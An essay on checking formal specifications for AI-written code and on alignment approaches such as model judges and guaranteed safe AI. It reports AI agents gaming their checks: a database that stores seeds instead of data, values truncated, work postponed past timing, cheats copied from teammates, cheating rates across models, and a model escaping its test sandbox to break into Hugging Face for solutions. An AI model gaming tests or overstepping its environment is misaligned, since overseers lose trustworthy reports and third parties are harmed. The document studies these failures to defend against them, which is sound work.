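| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 95.6 | 95.2 |

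With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most capable judge, the two methods were within a point of each other in all four languages. A single informed call to Gemini also beat claimcheck with Sonnet in every language, so choosing a better judge helped more than adding the translation. The translation may still be useful to people who can't read Dafny, because they can compare two English sentences.

### Checking with examples and questions

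Examples are another way to compare a specification with a requirement. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang et al., 2026) describes VeriSpecGen, a system in which a model splits the requirement into small parts and writes tests for each part. A request for the most frequent element in a list might have three parts: the list isn't empty, no other element occurs more often than the result, and a rule decides ties. For the list 1, 2, the tie rule might exclude the answer 2. If the specification accepts 2, the test for the tie rule fails, and the model repairs only the clause for that rule.

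On VERINA's specification tasks, this raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 59.0% to 86.6%. Qwen3-Coder-30B improved from 29.3% to 50.3%, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B from 15.8% to 23.0%. Qwen3-Coder-30B's score fell to 20.9%, lower than with no repair, when it had tests but didn't split the requirement into parts or trace failures to them.

In these experiments, a model wrote the program that produced the expected answers in VeriSpecGen's tests. If the model got the requirement wrong, the tests will push the specification towards the same error. Only the user can settle what the answer should be. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a possible result is correct.

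In Lahiri's example, a user requests the elements that two lists share. TiCoder shows the user a proposed result of 2, 2 for the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3. The user rejects it, and TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates. If each answer rules out half of the remaining programs, ten answers can narrow about 1,000 programs to one. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-generated code with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it.

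TiCoder asks only about inputs on which its candidates disagree. If all of them implement the requirement wrongly in the same way, TiCoder never asks the question that would expose the mistake.

### The regress objection

All these methods face the objection that whatever checks a specification also needs checking. Haiku's translation, Sonnet's comparison, or the program that supplied the expected answers could be wrong. A second judge could check the first, but the second would need checking too.

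Specifications written by experts also need checking. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a mistake in one of CLEVER's reference specifications, for a program that computes the area of a triangle from its base and height. Because of a misplaced condition, the specification restricts the result only when the base is zero, so it accepts an area of 999 for a base of 2 and a height of 3. A model's specification for the same task correctly required 3.

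A specification is usually much shorter than the work and its proofs, as with Signal's code, so people can feasibly check it by hand. But even careful readers can miss mistakes. The `remove_front` contract has only two lines, and a reader could easily miss the wrong index.

Another reply is that the checks don't have to be perfect if their errors are independent. If a specification is wrong with probability p, and two independent checks miss such errors with probabilities m₁ and m₂, the probability that a wrong specification gets through is

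p × m₁ × m₂.

With p = 10%, m₁ = 5.5% and m₂ = 20%, the probability is 0.11%, or about one specification in 900. If the second check misses everything that the first one misses, the probability rises to 0.55%.

The claimcheck results give some idea of how independent two checks are in practice. On the Lean statements, the reported rates imply about 213 mistakes for the informed single call and 156 for claimcheck. The two methods shared about 65 mistakes, compared with about 26 if their errors had been independent. A second check therefore helped, but less than the formula suggests. Both methods used Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and using another company's model for one of them might reduce the overlap.

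The best reply is that the regress ends with the person who made the request, because a specification is right if it matches what that person wants. The person doesn't have to read the contract. Asking them whether 1, 2, 3 should become 1, 2 is enough to find the mistake in `remove_front`. People can still answer carelessly, and developers in the TiCoder study misjudged 16% of the code even with the tool's help.

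A harder problem is knowing which cases to ask about. A misreading like the one in `remove_front` changes the result for almost every array, so nearly any example reveals it. But the rule that Mistral Large left out matters only when a card company approves part of a payment. In Dubray's tests with the emulator, the restaurant's own code broke this rule in some situations, recording payments of $16.80 for orders of $21.80 and marking the orders as paid. Any restaurant owner could say at once that this is wrong, but someone would first have to think of asking about partial approvals.

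## What happens when a model works to pass the check

If a specification leaves out the rule for partly approved card payments, the checker accepts code that breaks the rule. Whether the checker ever receives such code depends on the implementer, which can arrive at it in three ways:

- **By chance.** The model makes an ordinary mistake in a place that the specification doesn't cover.
- **Through repeated attempts.** The model keeps changing its code until a version passes, and using the gap is easier than doing the job.
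- **Through training.** The model's developer rewarded it for passing checks, and it learned that using gaps earns the reward.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between chance and search with a race, a bug that appears only when two parts of a program run in an unlucky order. A race that gets into a program by accident and is missed by the tests is an ordinary mistake, but if an agent speeds up the program by removing the locks that prevent races, and the tests miss the result, the paper calls it reward hacking. The agent need not intend to deceive, because a search that keeps the fastest version that passes the tests will keep this one.

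### What a pass is worth

Suppose two models each attempt 100 jobs under the same specification. The figures are invented, and the pass rates are the same as in the earlier cost example.

| Implementer | Right and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Rejected | Wrong share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | 20 | 5 | 75 | 1 in 5 |
| Expensive model | 78 | 2 | 20 | 1 in 40 |

If r is the share of attempts that are right and accepted, and w the share that are wrong but accepted, the probability that an accepted result is wrong is

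w / (r + w).

A pass from the cheap model is therefore much weaker evidence, even though the specification and the checker are the same. If the specification were faithful and the check covered every input, the 5 and the 2 would both be zero, and it wouldn't matter which model wrote the code.

If the attempts are independent, retrying doesn't change these shares, and the first attempt to pass is still four times as likely to be right as wrong. But retrying does increase the number of wrong programs in use. With one attempt per job, 5 jobs out of 100 end with a wrong program that everyone believes is right. With up to four attempts, the cheap model passes on 68% of jobs, and out of 100 jobs about 55 end with a right program and 14 with a wrong one. With unlimited attempts, 20 end with a wrong one.

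The problem gets worse if some jobs are harder than others. Suppose the cheap model always does 20 of the 100 jobs correctly and always gets the other 80 wrong, but each wrong answer has a 1 in 16 chance of being accepted. The first attempt gives the same result as before, with 20 right and 5 wrong. With up to four attempts per job, the check accepts 20 right answers and about 18 wrong ones, so nearly half of the accepted work is wrong. A pass on the first attempt is then much better evidence of a correct answer than a pass on the tenth, which is another reason to limit the number of attempts.

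### The database that didn't store its data

Search can find gaps that a person would never think of. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel et al., 2026) presents Jitskit, a system in which coding agents write a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. The agents get a specification that covers the hardware, the expected workload and the required properties. They write a version, then repeatedly test it, measure its speed and revise it.

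On one workload, the agent made no progress for about 12 rounds, and then its database became about six times as fast. A reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads data. The benchmark computes each test value from the key and a small seed. The agent used this to store only a 16-byte seed for each key, instead of the value, and recalculate the value at every read. The recalculated values were identical to the originals, so the database passed its correctness tests.

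Liu and colleagues' example specification shows why this saves so much time. It has 250 million keys, each with a 100-byte value, for a total of 25 GB of values, and it limits memory to 8 GB. The seeds take only 4 GB, so they fit in memory and the database no longer has to fetch values from disk. But the database would be useless for storing anything the benchmark hadn't generated.

Krentsel and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, blame two gaps. The requirements didn't state that the database must keep whatever values its users supply, and the benchmark's values were predictable, unlike real data. They add that a proof closes neither kind of gap. That is right in general, but a proof could have caught this shortcut. The example specification requires a read to return the last value written, and the shortcut does this only for values from the benchmark's generator. If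 a verifier had to prove the requirement for every possible value, the shortcut would fail unless the proof also assumed that all values come from that generator.

Another of Jitskit's shortcuts relied on such an assumption. Databases often use a hash function to decide where to put each key. In a recording of requests to a cache at Meta, the keys were densely packed whole numbers, so the agent removed the hash function and used the keys as positions. This made the database much faster, but it would silently return wrong data with other kinds of key. Liu and colleagues note that this would be a legitimate optimisation if the real keys always had this form and the specification included this fact.

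Claude Code also worked from the specifications by itself, with the same model and number of rounds but without Jitskit's auditing. It took shortcuts on several. In one case it truncated values to a fixed length, and in another it postponed part of the work until after the timed portion of the test.

A correctness proof can stop agents from breaking a program as they make it faster. Agents repeatedly rewrote the compression library lean-zip for speed, and its correctness proof had to pass Lean's checker again after each change. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a benchmark in which lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust implementation, although other libraries were faster.

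A proof that code gives correct answers doesn't cover its speed, so a search can still fit the code to the benchmark that measures speed. *The engine knew the row numbers* (2026) describes an example in GenDB-V, a Cornell system in which agents write database engines and then formally verify them. The code gives correct answers on every database, but some of its speed depends on how the benchmark's data generator numbers the rows. A buyer with differently numbered rows would get the right answers more slowly than advertised.

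### Attempts that learn from each other

Jitskit's attempts weren't independent, because each one built on the results of earlier ones. Agents that see each other's work can also pick up each other's cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents in total. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests counts as accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

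Rejecting the cheat didn't help much. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. The effect carried over to new problems with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record.

A developer who retries a failed job should therefore probably not show the next model the previous model's code. But models find many more proofs when they can read the checker's error messages, so passing on the messages without the code seems a reasonable compromise, though Vaid's experiments didn't test it.

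### How often models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model cheated, for eight of the 20 models. The figures for the two Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

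| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Price doesn't explain the ranking. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra cost the same per token, but Fable cheated about five times as often. GPT-6.2 Sol is cheaper than both and cheated less than Fable. The models also differ in age, developer and training.

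A model's training may affect its tendency to cheat more than its ability does. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every capability evaluation the institute examined. According to CyberScoop, the institute found no relation between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and the researchers suspect that developers' training and alignment methods are responsible.

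Gray Swan's rates can't replace the invented figures of 5 and 2 in the table of accepted work, because the test also counts actions that cross a boundary without producing a wrong result. In Faisal's example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), which covers 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, is a closer match to the invented table. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but solved the task without cheating only 26.1% of the time, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, for example by looking up a published solution. The check only compared the final answer with the right one, so it couldn't detect how the model had found it. Code that has to meet a contract leaves less room for this, because there is usually no single answer to look up.

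### Training on verifier feedback

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned a reward more likely. When a verifier assigns the rewards, only valid proofs earn them. But if the model also writes the specification, it can earn the reward by writing one that is easy to meet.

*Re:Form* (2025) trained a model to write Dafny specifications for existing code and rewarded it when the verifier confirmed that the code met them. The model learned to write weak specifications that verified trivially. A specification that is always true gets the full reward for any program, so this reward gives the model no reason to write a more informative one.

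*SpecRL* (2026) changes the reward to deal with this. Before training, the researchers prepare examples of behaviour that the code can't produce. The reward is higher when a specification rejects more of these examples, much as a completeness score rises when more mutants fail. This discourages weak specifications, but it treats the existing code as correct even where it has bugs.

In a handoff, the implementer receives the specification instead of writing it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, 2026) trained models under similar conditions. The model gets a fixed specification and has to write the code and its proof. It can run the verifier, read the errors and revise its work for up to 20 turns.

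A plain pass-or-fail reward gives the model nothing to learn from when all of its attempts at a task fail. Ma and colleagues therefore also give partial credit for the obligations that the verifier can prove, which are the separate conditions that make up a full proof. They group the obligations by kind, calculate the share proved in each group and take a weighted average. Suppose a task has two postconditions, with a weight of 1, and four conditions about safe memory access, with a weight of 0.5. A program that meets one postcondition and all four memory conditions scores

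(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5 ≈ 0.67.

The number of obligations is fixed before the model starts. Otherwise, the model could raise its score by adding easy ones, such as the loop invariant "true".

The reward also includes an audit that can overrule the verifier. It compares the submitted specification with the original, and searches the proof for anything that the model assumed instead of proving. The scores make cheating a bad choice:

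| What the model submits | Score |
|---|---|
| A complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| An honest but unfinished proof | 0 to 1 |
| A proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing | −1.5 |
| A proof that assumes something it had to prove | −2 or less |

With this reward, a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters improved from 66.1% to 93.5% on held-out DafnyBench tasks that required both code and proof. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.7% on the same tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 97.6%. These figures count only work that passed the audit, so the model didn't get its score by changing specifications or adding assumptions. The 93.5% may be slightly high, because it comes from the version of the trained model that did best on the held-out tasks.

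An otherwise identical run with a pass-or-fail reward reached only 71.0%. That run also had the audit, so the difference shows the benefit of partial credit, not how much the model would have cheated without an audit. Ma and colleagues do reproduce one session, though, in which a model tried an unsound shortcut and lost points for it.

Cheating learned in training may also spread to other behaviour. InternetUA cites an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. If cheating does spread like this, a cheap model trained on a badly designed check could be a risky implementer even when its current specification has no gap.

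### Making gaps harder to use

Telling a model not to cheat helps but does not reliably prevent it. In Kouremetis's tests, the strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still got some of their passes by cheating, and four cheated more often with the instructions than without them.

A specification is safer if the implementer can't edit it. The specification half of Ma and colleagues' audit enforces this by rejecting any clause the model has weakened, strengthened, added or dropped. Lean's comparator does the same for a theorem statement. The checker's answers need protection as well. In July 2026, an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test escaped from its isolated environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's solutions. Krentsel and colleagues classify this as reward hacking and recommend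 verifying before the test begins that the environment is isolated.

Fixing the specification is little use if a proof can simply assume that the code meets it. Developers should therefore list everything a proof assumes and reject any axiom, unfinished lemma or code excluded from verification that the specification's author didn't allow. A program can do this quickly because it only has to look for a known set of constructs.

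Developers can also hide some checks from the implementer. To remedy the problem with the database, Liu and colleagues put hidden random data in the test values, different in every run, and restarted the database to see whether the data survived. In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), which has agents build whole projects from vague requests, the models consistently passed more of the public tests than of an enhanced set. This shows that results on visible tests are too optimistic, but it doesn't prove that the models tailored their code to those tests, since the enhanced tests may simply be harder.

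Suppose hidden tests in the invented example catch four out of five wrong programs and never reject a right one. The cheap model is then left with 20 right programs and 1 wrong one, so its share of wrong programs falls from 1 in 5 to 1 in 21. The expensive model's share falls from 1 in 40 to about 1 in 200.

This works only while the tests stay hidden. If the developer reports each failure to the model and asks for another attempt, the model is soon working to pass the hidden tests too. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, recommends keeping some test cases out of the development loop. A proof doesn't have this problem for the properties it covers, because a sound checker rejects any attempted proof of a false theorem, even if the model knows the theorem in advance.

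When somebody finds a gap in the specification, it needs repair as well as the code. Liu and colleagues gave Jitskit a memory budget of 8 GB, and the agent wrote a database that used all 8 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the test starting. The researchers added a field for spare memory to the specification, and the same agent then left about 15% free. Jitskit also has an auditor, a separate agent that reads the code every few rounds, looks for behaviour that passes the tests but violates their purpose, and adds tests to rule it out. People can review the new tests before keeping them for later projects.

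Each repair closes only the gap somebody noticed, and further search may find another. An auditor can also write a test that forbids something legitimate, such as using consecutive keys as positions when the real keys are consecutive. After a repair, the developer should run the new check on everything the old one accepted, since other programs may already be using the same gap.

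## Requirements that cannot be written formally

Someone who finds a gap in a database's specification can usually close it by adding another exact condition, such as a limit on memory, but requirements such as "be helpful" or "do no harm" have no exact condition to start from.

Suppose a hospital tells an AI assistant to do no harm, and a nurse asks it how much of a painkiller to give a patient. The right dose depends on the patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines. A formal specification could refer to all of these, but the checker would also need a correct theory of how the drug affects the body.

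The hospital would also have to define harm. Nausea or an hour of avoidable pain might count, and a doctor and an insurer could reasonably choose different definitions. An institution can settle this by choosing one, as a legislature does when it sets a blood-alcohol limit for drivers.

A definition still leaves some cases open. One patient wants as little pain as possible, while another would accept more pain to stay awake during a family visit. People decide such cases one at a time and may still disagree afterwards. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Resnik & Hosseini on Debatable Alignment* (2026), David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini have proposed a framework that separates "debatable alignment" from both alignment and misalignment. A formal specification has no such category, because it either allows an output or forbids it.

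Some requirements that sound ethical are easy to formalise. For example, "two loan applicants who differ only in sex get the same decision" is a hyperproperty, which a verifier can check by comparing two runs. For requirements that nobody can formalise, developers and researchers have proposed several substitutes.

### Behaviour documents and model judges

AI companies already use one substitute, a document in ordinary language that describes how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. Given this document and a conversation, a model can judge whether the reply complies.

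The judge model can use whatever its training covered about medicine or good manners, so nobody has to define harm in advance. But a pass means only that one model classified one reply as compliant.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Thinking Machines Lab and elsewhere looked for contradictions and gaps in these documents. They wrote requests that forced a model to choose between two legitimate values, and sent them to 12 frontier models. The models' responses differed significantly in more than 70,000 cases. The researchers also checked the responses of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's document. All five violated it 5 to 13 times as often on the requests that caused the most disagreement.

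Some of the principles conflicted. For example, a model that assumes the best about a user's intentions may give out information that a safety rule restricts. Other passages had more than one reasonable reading.

When models disagree about an instruction, it is reasonable to suspect that the instruction is ambiguous, which is also why a developer can test a contract by having two cheap models implement it. Comparing models from different companies is less informative, because each company trains its models on its own document.

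The three models used as judges agreed only moderately about which replies complied, so a compliance score depends partly on who or what does the judging.

Even a fairly accurate judge can give a misleading score. Suppose 1% of a model's replies violate the document, and the judge flags 90% of the bad replies and 5% of the good ones. In 10,000 replies, it flags 90 bad ones and 495 good ones, so the measured violation rate is 5.85%, almost six times the true rate. The same judge works well as a filter, since only about 0.1% of the replies it passes are bad.

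Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Lopopolo (2026), in *Aligned to whom?*, complains that models write overly defensive error-handling code because non-experts rewarded it during training. He expects every automated judge and scoring guide to have similar faults. This is one software engineer's opinion, without measurements, but if all the judges had been trained to favor such code, adding more of them wouldn't reveal the error.

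With this method, a developer can promise that a particular judge accepted a certain share of conversations from a certain source. This helps compare two versions of a model, but it doesn't establish how the model behaves in conversations outside the sample.

### An expensive model as the specification

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed ways to train a model so that it never fails catastrophically, even on unusual inputs. He was mainly concerned with models using their intelligence to do damage, rather than with ordinary mistakes.

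One method is adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make the model fail and the developer trains the model on them. Christiano worried that some failures would always escape the search. Suppose the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A day-long search finds 16 failures, and a year-long search finds 24. If a million copies of the model then run for a year, their users could encounter 44.

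*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tested the method on a model that continued stories. A second model, a classifier, had to block any continuation in which somebody got hurt. Even before adversarial training, the classifier cut the share of bad continuations from about 2.4% to 0.003% on ordinary stories. Adversarial training left that figure unchanged but doubled the time people with a special tool needed to find an input that got past the classifier, from 13 minutes to 26.

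Verification would cover every input, but it needs a specification. Christiano suggested using a model as one. He starts with an overseer, a person or system that can recognise a catastrophic output. The developer trains a slow, expensive model, E, to imitate the overseer's judgement, and then tries to prove that a fast model, F, always satisfies it:

for every input x, E accepts F(x) as a response to x.

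E can be very slow because the developer needs it only for the proof and runs only F afterwards. If the proof succeeds, F is as reliable as E on this point and much cheaper to run.

The overseer would have to be more capable than F, or F could do damage that the overseer doesn't recognise. Christiano hoped to build such an overseer through amplification, in which many copies of a simpler system work together on each question. A developer who trusts a model of the simpler system can use it to build a trusted model of the whole group. The simplest system still needs a specification from another source, and Christiano suggested limiting that system to a narrow range of questions.

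One reply to Christiano objected that a guarantee for every input would take orders of magnitude more queries to the specification than training does, and that the gap would grow with the complexity of the environment. Suppose F reads a form with 40 yes-or-no boxes, and one query to E costs a cent. Training on 10,000 forms costs $100. There are about 1.1 trillion possible forms, so checking them all would cost about $11 billion. Adding ten more boxes would multiply that cost by 1,024.

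A verifier for ordinary code analyzes a formula instead of trying every input. A neural network is also a formula, but it contains billions of numbers, so the verifier may have no better shortcut than running E.

Christiano replied that the difficulty of verification depends on the property. Suppose the rule is that F must never disable its own monitoring. A randomly chosen network would almost never do this, and for any capable model there is probably a similar one that obeys the rule. F might then satisfy the rule by a wide margin, so a rough proof would be enough. For example, if a danger score must stay below 100 and never actually exceeds 12, the verifier can succeed by proving that it stays below 60.

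This seems right for a few simple prohibitions, but it is less promising for "be helpful", because most networks aren't helpful and a small change can make a helpful answer useless.

The proof would also carry over E's mistakes. If E wrongly accepts some harmful replies, F can give those replies and still pass. Training F until it satisfies E may teach it to give exactly those replies, just as the coding agent found that its database didn't need to store any data.

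A less demanding approach is to train F on E's verdicts without proving anything. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that the developer then gets a guarantee only about average behaviour, and only if the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training inputs. A rare disaster would hardly change that average, so the guarantee does not rule one out.

The Alignment Research Center is working on a way to estimate, from a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), how often the model would do something unacceptable. In principle, this could work even for behaviour so rare that no test had ever produced an example. The result would be an estimate rather than a proof, and somebody would still have to define "unacceptable" in a form that the calculation can use.

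### A safety specification over a model of the world

A third approach keeps the formal specification and adds a formal description of the world it applies to. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, gives this family of methods its name and describes its components:

- **A world model** predicts, in mathematical terms, what the AI system's actions will do to its surroundings.
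- **A safety specification** defines formally which of those effects people will accept.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a reservoir that can hold 100 units of water and now contains 90. The safety specification requires the level to be at most 100 in the morning. According to the world model, at most 15 units will flow in overnight. The system plans to release 8, so the level can't exceed 90 + 15 − 8 = 97, and the verifier approves the plan.

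If a storm brings 20 units, the level reaches 102 and the reservoir overflows. The proof contains no error, but the world model is wrong. Proofs about compiled programs also depend on a model, but that model describes a processor, which, unlike a river, is designed to follow a published manual.

One remedy is to use many world models and require the plan to be safe in all of them. If W is the set of models, S the safety specification and ε the largest acceptable risk, the guarantee is

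for every w in W: the probability, according to w, that the plan violates S is at most ε.

The plan above fails if more than 18 units flow in. If three weather models put the chance of this at 0.1%, 0.4% and 2%, the verifier can guarantee only that the risk is at most 2%, the worst of the three figures. A larger set of models is more likely to include one close to the truth, but makes the guarantee harder to achieve. Suppose another model gives a 10% chance that 60 units flow in, and the gates can release only 20. No plan can then bring the guaranteed risk below 10%.

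The specification can also be too weak. "At most 100 in the morning" allows the system to release 20 units every night, which could eventually leave the town without drinking water.

Dalrymple, writing as davidad, sets out the assumptions behind an earlier version of the plan in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He assumes that people can build and understand a world model accurate enough for the job. He also assumes that a catastrophe is very unlikely if certain features of the future, which people can understand, all stay close to zero. Finally, he assumes that a model checker will be able to prove limits on an AI system's behaviour soon enough to be useful. He considers these assumptions plausible and expects that if one is false, people will find out before they deploy the system.

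That last expectation is convincing for the model checker, since a developer would notice the missing proof, but less so for the other two. In the reservoir example, everything passed, and nobody discovered that the world model was wrong until the storm.

A reader who summarised the plan raised another problem, which is that the search for a policy that satisfies the theorem may find one that exploits a flaw in the world model. A second reader thought the plan far too ambitious and suggested starting with simulated worlds much simpler than ours.

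davidad also discusses why anyone should write a formal specification at all. People judge formal statements badly, even when these are only a few hundred lines long, so it might seem better to rely on their informal judgement directly. He answers that informal judgement is inconsistent, both between people and within one person. His aim isn't to formalise everything that people value. He wants a property that rules out some of the worst outcomes and guarantees a minimum of good ones, and he compares this to the way laws draw clear lines around bad acts.

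This is the best argument for the approach. A limit on the water level prevents one serious harm and anyone can understand it, even though it doesn't define harm. His other example is less reassuring. He notes that at least three people have reviewed each of the billions of lines in Google's highly reliable codebase. But Google also runs its code, and finds many bugs when something breaks. People would have to get much of a safety specification for the whole world right before the first serious failure.

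Even a limited proof leaves fewer places to look for danger. According to *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, an attacker can no longer exploit a difference between the code and its specification. The attacker can still exploit differences between the specification and the world, and side channels, such as information that leaks through a program's timing. In the reservoir example, engineers could spend their time on the weather models and the gates instead of the control software.

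Dalrymple has since replaced the earlier plan with Safeguarded AI, a programme for which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced £59 million. Its intended uses include narrower systems such as electricity grids, which seem much better places to start because engineers already have tested models of these systems and agree on many of the failures to prevent.

### Leaving people out of the top specification

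Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who works on formal verification, thinks that a larger system can be easier to specify than one of its parts. In *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* (2026), he gives the example of a garage-door opener that he and colleagues verified. The proof covers a cryptographic protocol and the software beneath it, and shows that only the holder of a private key can open or close the door over the internet.

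Such a system has specifications between its layers, such as one for the programming language, and these can be much longer than the specification for the whole system. Suppose a program reads the 101st item of a list with 100 items. The proof about the program assumes that the read returns a harmless default value, but the proof about the compiler treats it as a programmer error, after which the compiled code may do anything, including skip a safety check. As in the exam program, the two parts fail when combined, even though each is correct by its own specification.

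If the developers prove the whole system together, this disagreement makes the proof fail. Any remaining mistake in a middle specification can't affect the main result, so an auditor only has to read the top and bottom specifications.

Chlipala applies the same reasoning to AI alignment. He compares human values, which evolved without any pressure to be understandable to a computer, to complicated old software, the worst thing to put in a specification. Each concern may interact with every other, and a proof may have to deal with many of these pairs separately. Ten concerns make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. He would therefore prefer a top-level specification that doesn't mention people. An AI system could still build a detailed model of people as an internal part, and the proof would only have to show that this model helped achieve the top-level goal.

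He also has a philosophical reason. Life has many layers, from cells to organisms to societies, and he doesn't see why individual people should be the layer that determines an AI system's values. He adds that people 150 years ago might have thought it obvious that only their own race counted.

The engineering argument is sound for the middle layers, but it doesn't show that people can be left out of the top specification. "Only the key holder can open the door" works as a top specification because it is short and the garage's owner can see that it is what they want. A specification for a helpful assistant would have to meet the same two conditions. If it didn't mention people, they would need another reason to believe that meeting it was good for them, and establishing that reason would be the difficult part of the problem.

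The philosophical argument has a similar difficulty. The people who commission a system have good reason to care about their own values, even if human values have no special place in the universe, because they will have to live with the results.

Chlipala acknowledges that existing proofs of this kind assume perfect knowledge of the layer below. An AI system in the world would face uncertainty, and would sometimes run on a platform that someone else controls and wants to misuse. The same problem affects the reservoir's world model.

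### What happens when nobody writes the rules down

Ordinary software also follows rules that nobody has written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that break such rules. A bug oracle is a signal that something has gone wrong, such as a crash. An image decoder that returns the wrong colour gives no such signal, so an automated tool that detects only crashes will miss the bug.

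The researchers took 21 known bugs from four projects, including nine from the database SQLite and eight from the image library image-png. They gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, the faulty code without the fix, and compared four methods:

- **Code review.** The model reads the code as an agent, forms a theory about what might be wrong and tests it.
- **Informal proof.** The model tries to argue, without a proof checker, that the code is correct. A step that doesn't work may reveal a bug.
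- **Fuzzing.** The model helps a fuzzer test the code.
- **Symbolic execution.** The model works with a tool that runs the code on symbols instead of particular values, and calculates which inputs would lead to each path through the code.

*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the results of testing several methods for finding bugs. Each method had three runs per bug, with up to 1,000 inputs per run. It was counted as finding a bug if at least one input gave different results in the faulty and fixed versions of the code. In half of the trials, the researchers also gave the model the rule the code was supposed to follow.

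| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal proof | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 |

The simplest methods worked best, with or without the rule. In the symbolic execution trials with the rule, the model found 13 bugs by reading the code, but the tool confirmed only two. Fuzzing found only one bug even with the rule, probably because its inputs didn't reach the unusual cases where the bugs appeared.

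With the rule supplied, code review found nearly twice as many bugs, and informal proof found more than twice as many. This is good evidence for writing rules out before checking code, even when nobody plans to write a formal proof.

The benefit in practice is probably smaller. The researchers knew which rule each bug had broken, so giving the model that rule also hinted at where to look. A developer who doesn't know about a bug might have to write 200 rules to include the one that matters, and the model would have to check the code against all of them, but the developer could reuse the list after every change to the code.

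More capable models also depend less on the rules. In code review without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Because some of the bugs dated from as early as 2016, the researchers also checked whether the models remembered them from training by asking about the bugs without showing the code. In a separate round of tests, the researchers used the methods to find new bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler, the security project Caliptra and the part of Linux that checks small programs before the kernel runs them.

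A model that infers a rule from code may infer the wrong one, as happened with the function that calculates the date of Easter. Writing the rule down gives a person a chance to correct it. Tolmach and Klaus add that a formal description is useful even without a proof, because developers can use it to test later changes or generate code.

The security company Trail of Bits took this further when it reviewed Miden, a virtual machine that produces proofs of its own computations. Before the code review began, the company's AI agents spent six months building tools, including a Lean model of how the machine runs programs. Dahlgren (2026) reports in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* that the tools found a missing check, whose absence would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal users' money. The work in Lean also produced 95 proofs about Miden's core library. Six months is a long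 preparation for one review, but Miden previously had almost no developer tools, and the company can reuse the new ones.

The same habit can improve a behaviour document. When two judges disagree about a reply, the company can decide the case and add the decision to the document as an example. The hospital might add that a patient who wants to stay awake may choose a lower dose. Such an example won't define harm, but it will leave later judges with one less case to guess about.
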